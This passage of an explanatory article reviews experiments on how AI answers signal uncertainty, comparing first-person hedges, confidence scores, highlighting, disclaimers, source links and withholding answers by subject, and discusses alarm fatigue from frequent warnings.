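Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect on overall agreement and accuracy. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. First-person hedges may have made people more careful in general. On wrong answers without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge.

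Better placement alone would not have solved the problem, because people still accepted 48% of the wrong answers that had a first-person hedge.

The group without AI did best overall, but only because the AI was wrong so often. If the AI had been right on 90% of the questions and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 83% correctly when the AI didn't hedge and 86% when it hedged in the first person, compared with 77% without AI.

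The exact wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that, in a simulated trivia task, people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". The percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

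By contrast, people in the medical test agreed with 73% of the answers that had a first-person hedge. The explanation with links that followed the hedge may have weakened it. Some people would also have reached the same answer on their own.

Microsoft uses first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with their own users.

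### Scores, highlighting and disclaimers

Displaying a model's actual confidence signals has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

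None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers, perhaps because the words without highlighting looked more trustworthy. People checked answers less when they saw the diagram. They clicked a link on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without any confidence information, and did fewer web searches.

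The scores may have failed because the model gave high scores to wrong answers too. Each group also had only 48 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Bo and colleagues compared highlighting with a fixed disclaimer that told people to verify the information. They gave 400 people two logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars, and asked how many beans were in each jar. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had chosen to be good or bad, and answered again.

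The disclaimer improved the appropriate reliance ratio on the logic questions but not on the estimates. Highlighting did not improve the ratio on either. On the logic questions, highlighting made people reject wrong advice more often, but they also tended to reject correct advice more often.

These results may not carry over to factual questions, which the researchers deliberately left out. A person can find a flaw in an argument by thinking about it, but has to know or look up when a bridge opened.

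Highlighting can also discourage people from looking further. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search results to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Orange highlighting on uncertain passages lowered trust, even when confident passages were highlighted in green. People who saw highlighting also clicked less and spent less time on the results. A general explanation of how AI search works, including its pros and cons, did not change trust on average.

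### Links to sources

In Li and Aral's experiment, links to sources raised people's trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The experiment did not measure whether people ended up with the right answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones.

Both results make sense if seeing a link reassures people but reading the linked page can expose a mistake. In the medical test by Kim and colleagues, people clicked a link on only about a third of the questions. Even a reader who clicks may not learn much, since the pages that AI answers cite often don't fully support those answers.

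Showing the evidence beside each claim would save readers from having to click through to it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested this with answers to questions about research papers. Participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a change in behaviour. Its results still show why a drop in reported trust is poor evidence that a warning works.

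### Giving the reason for doubt

The table compares four messages that a system could give when it detects a risky question.

| Message | Result in these experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same disclaimer on every answer | Improved reliance on logic questions but not on estimates | Doesn't show which answers to check |
| Graded confidence | First-person hedges raised accuracy, but scores did not | Misses errors that the model makes confidently |
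| A stated reason | Not tested separately | The system has to find the true reason |
| No answer | Not tested directly | Withholds right answers too |

Telling users why an answer is doubtful could help them decide what to do next, because the right step depends on the reason. These experiments did not test whether it does. The messages in the next table are invented.

| Question | Message | What the user can do next |
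|---|---|---|
| Rare fact: when did a small-town bridge open? | "1911, but I found only one page that gives a date." | Ask the town's library, or accept the risk if it's for a quiz |
| Changed fact: who coaches a football club? | "Smith, as of January 2026. Coaches change often, and I haven't searched." | Tell the chatbot to search, or open the club's website |
| Contested question: does fasting help people with diabetes? | "A few small studies found benefits, but other sources advise against it." | Compare the sources, and ask a doctor before trying it |

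A user could not work out from a score of 60% which of these things to do. The score might be a fairly good estimate of the chance that the bridge opened in 1911. For the coach, it could be far too high, because most confidence signals don't detect outdated facts. For fasting, there is no single right answer for the score to apply to.

People look for a reason even when the system doesn't give one. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the AI was uncertain. Of these, 102 thought the AI couldn't answer the question, for example because it had found no information or conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, which would give them less reason to check the answer. The system could prevent such misunderstandings by stating its reason.

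The reason a system gives for doubting an answer would need to come from a check, such as how many pages a search found, how old they are, or whether they contradict each other. If the model made up a plausible reason instead, it might describe a settled fact as contested. The user could then waste time comparing sources or end up doubting something true.

### Withholding answers on a whole subject

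A company can also withhold AI answers on certain subjects, as Google did when Gemini declined questions about elections. Google's recent changes to AI Overviews on health were much narrower. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex.

Google then removed the summaries for particular search phrases but not for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). Storyboard18 reports that variations of those phrases still produced AI summaries. According to TechSpot, Google told reporters that it does not comment on individual removals and that it makes broad improvements when summaries "miss some context".

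Google's handling of Covid searches looks more like withholding AI answers by subject. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 searches across seven countries, AI summaries appeared for 51% of health searches but only 1% of those that mentioned Covid or coronavirus. The figures don't show whether Google had decided to exclude the subject.

In the medical test by Kim and colleagues, people without AI were right 32 percentage points more often than people who saw unhedged AI answers on questions the AI got wrong, and 11 points less often on questions it got right. At those rates, which are only a rough guide, withholding the AI's answers would improve accuracy only if more than about a quarter of them were wrong.

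That threshold comes from eight questions and paid participants, nearly all of whom searched the web when they had no AI. It would be higher for people who would otherwise give up or guess. Withholding an answer also does less harm in a search engine, where the ordinary results are still on the page, than in a chatbot, where a refusal may leave the user with nothing.

### The case against frequent warnings

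The more answers a system warns about, the less each warning means. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong. If it warns about 200 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, 30% of the answers with warnings are wrong, compared with 5% of the others. If it warns about 500, including 80 of the wrong ones, someone who checks every answer with a warning would find only 16% of them wrong, while the error rate among the others falls only to 4%.

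Users who keep seeing needless warnings may stop reading them, an effect called alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues say their disclaimer might stop working for this reason if people saw it for long enough. They suggest varying the wording or showing a disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. Their experiment could not test for alarm fatigue because participants saw only four pieces of advice.

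Users may also leave for a system that sounds more certain. In the medical test, people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, rating their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. One participant called it "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges did not reduce willingness, but they also had less effect on accuracy. The study asked people about their willingness after one session and did not track whether they switched.

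Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training models on people's preferences may also make the models' explanations sound too certain, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed ones.

Users may also assume that an answer without a warning is safe. The medical test showed no sign of this. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people who had seen hedges on other answers did at least as well as people who never saw any. But the hedges were placed at random, so they gave no indication of which answers were right. If users of a real system learned over months that answers without warnings were usually right, they might stop checking those answers, even the outdated ones.
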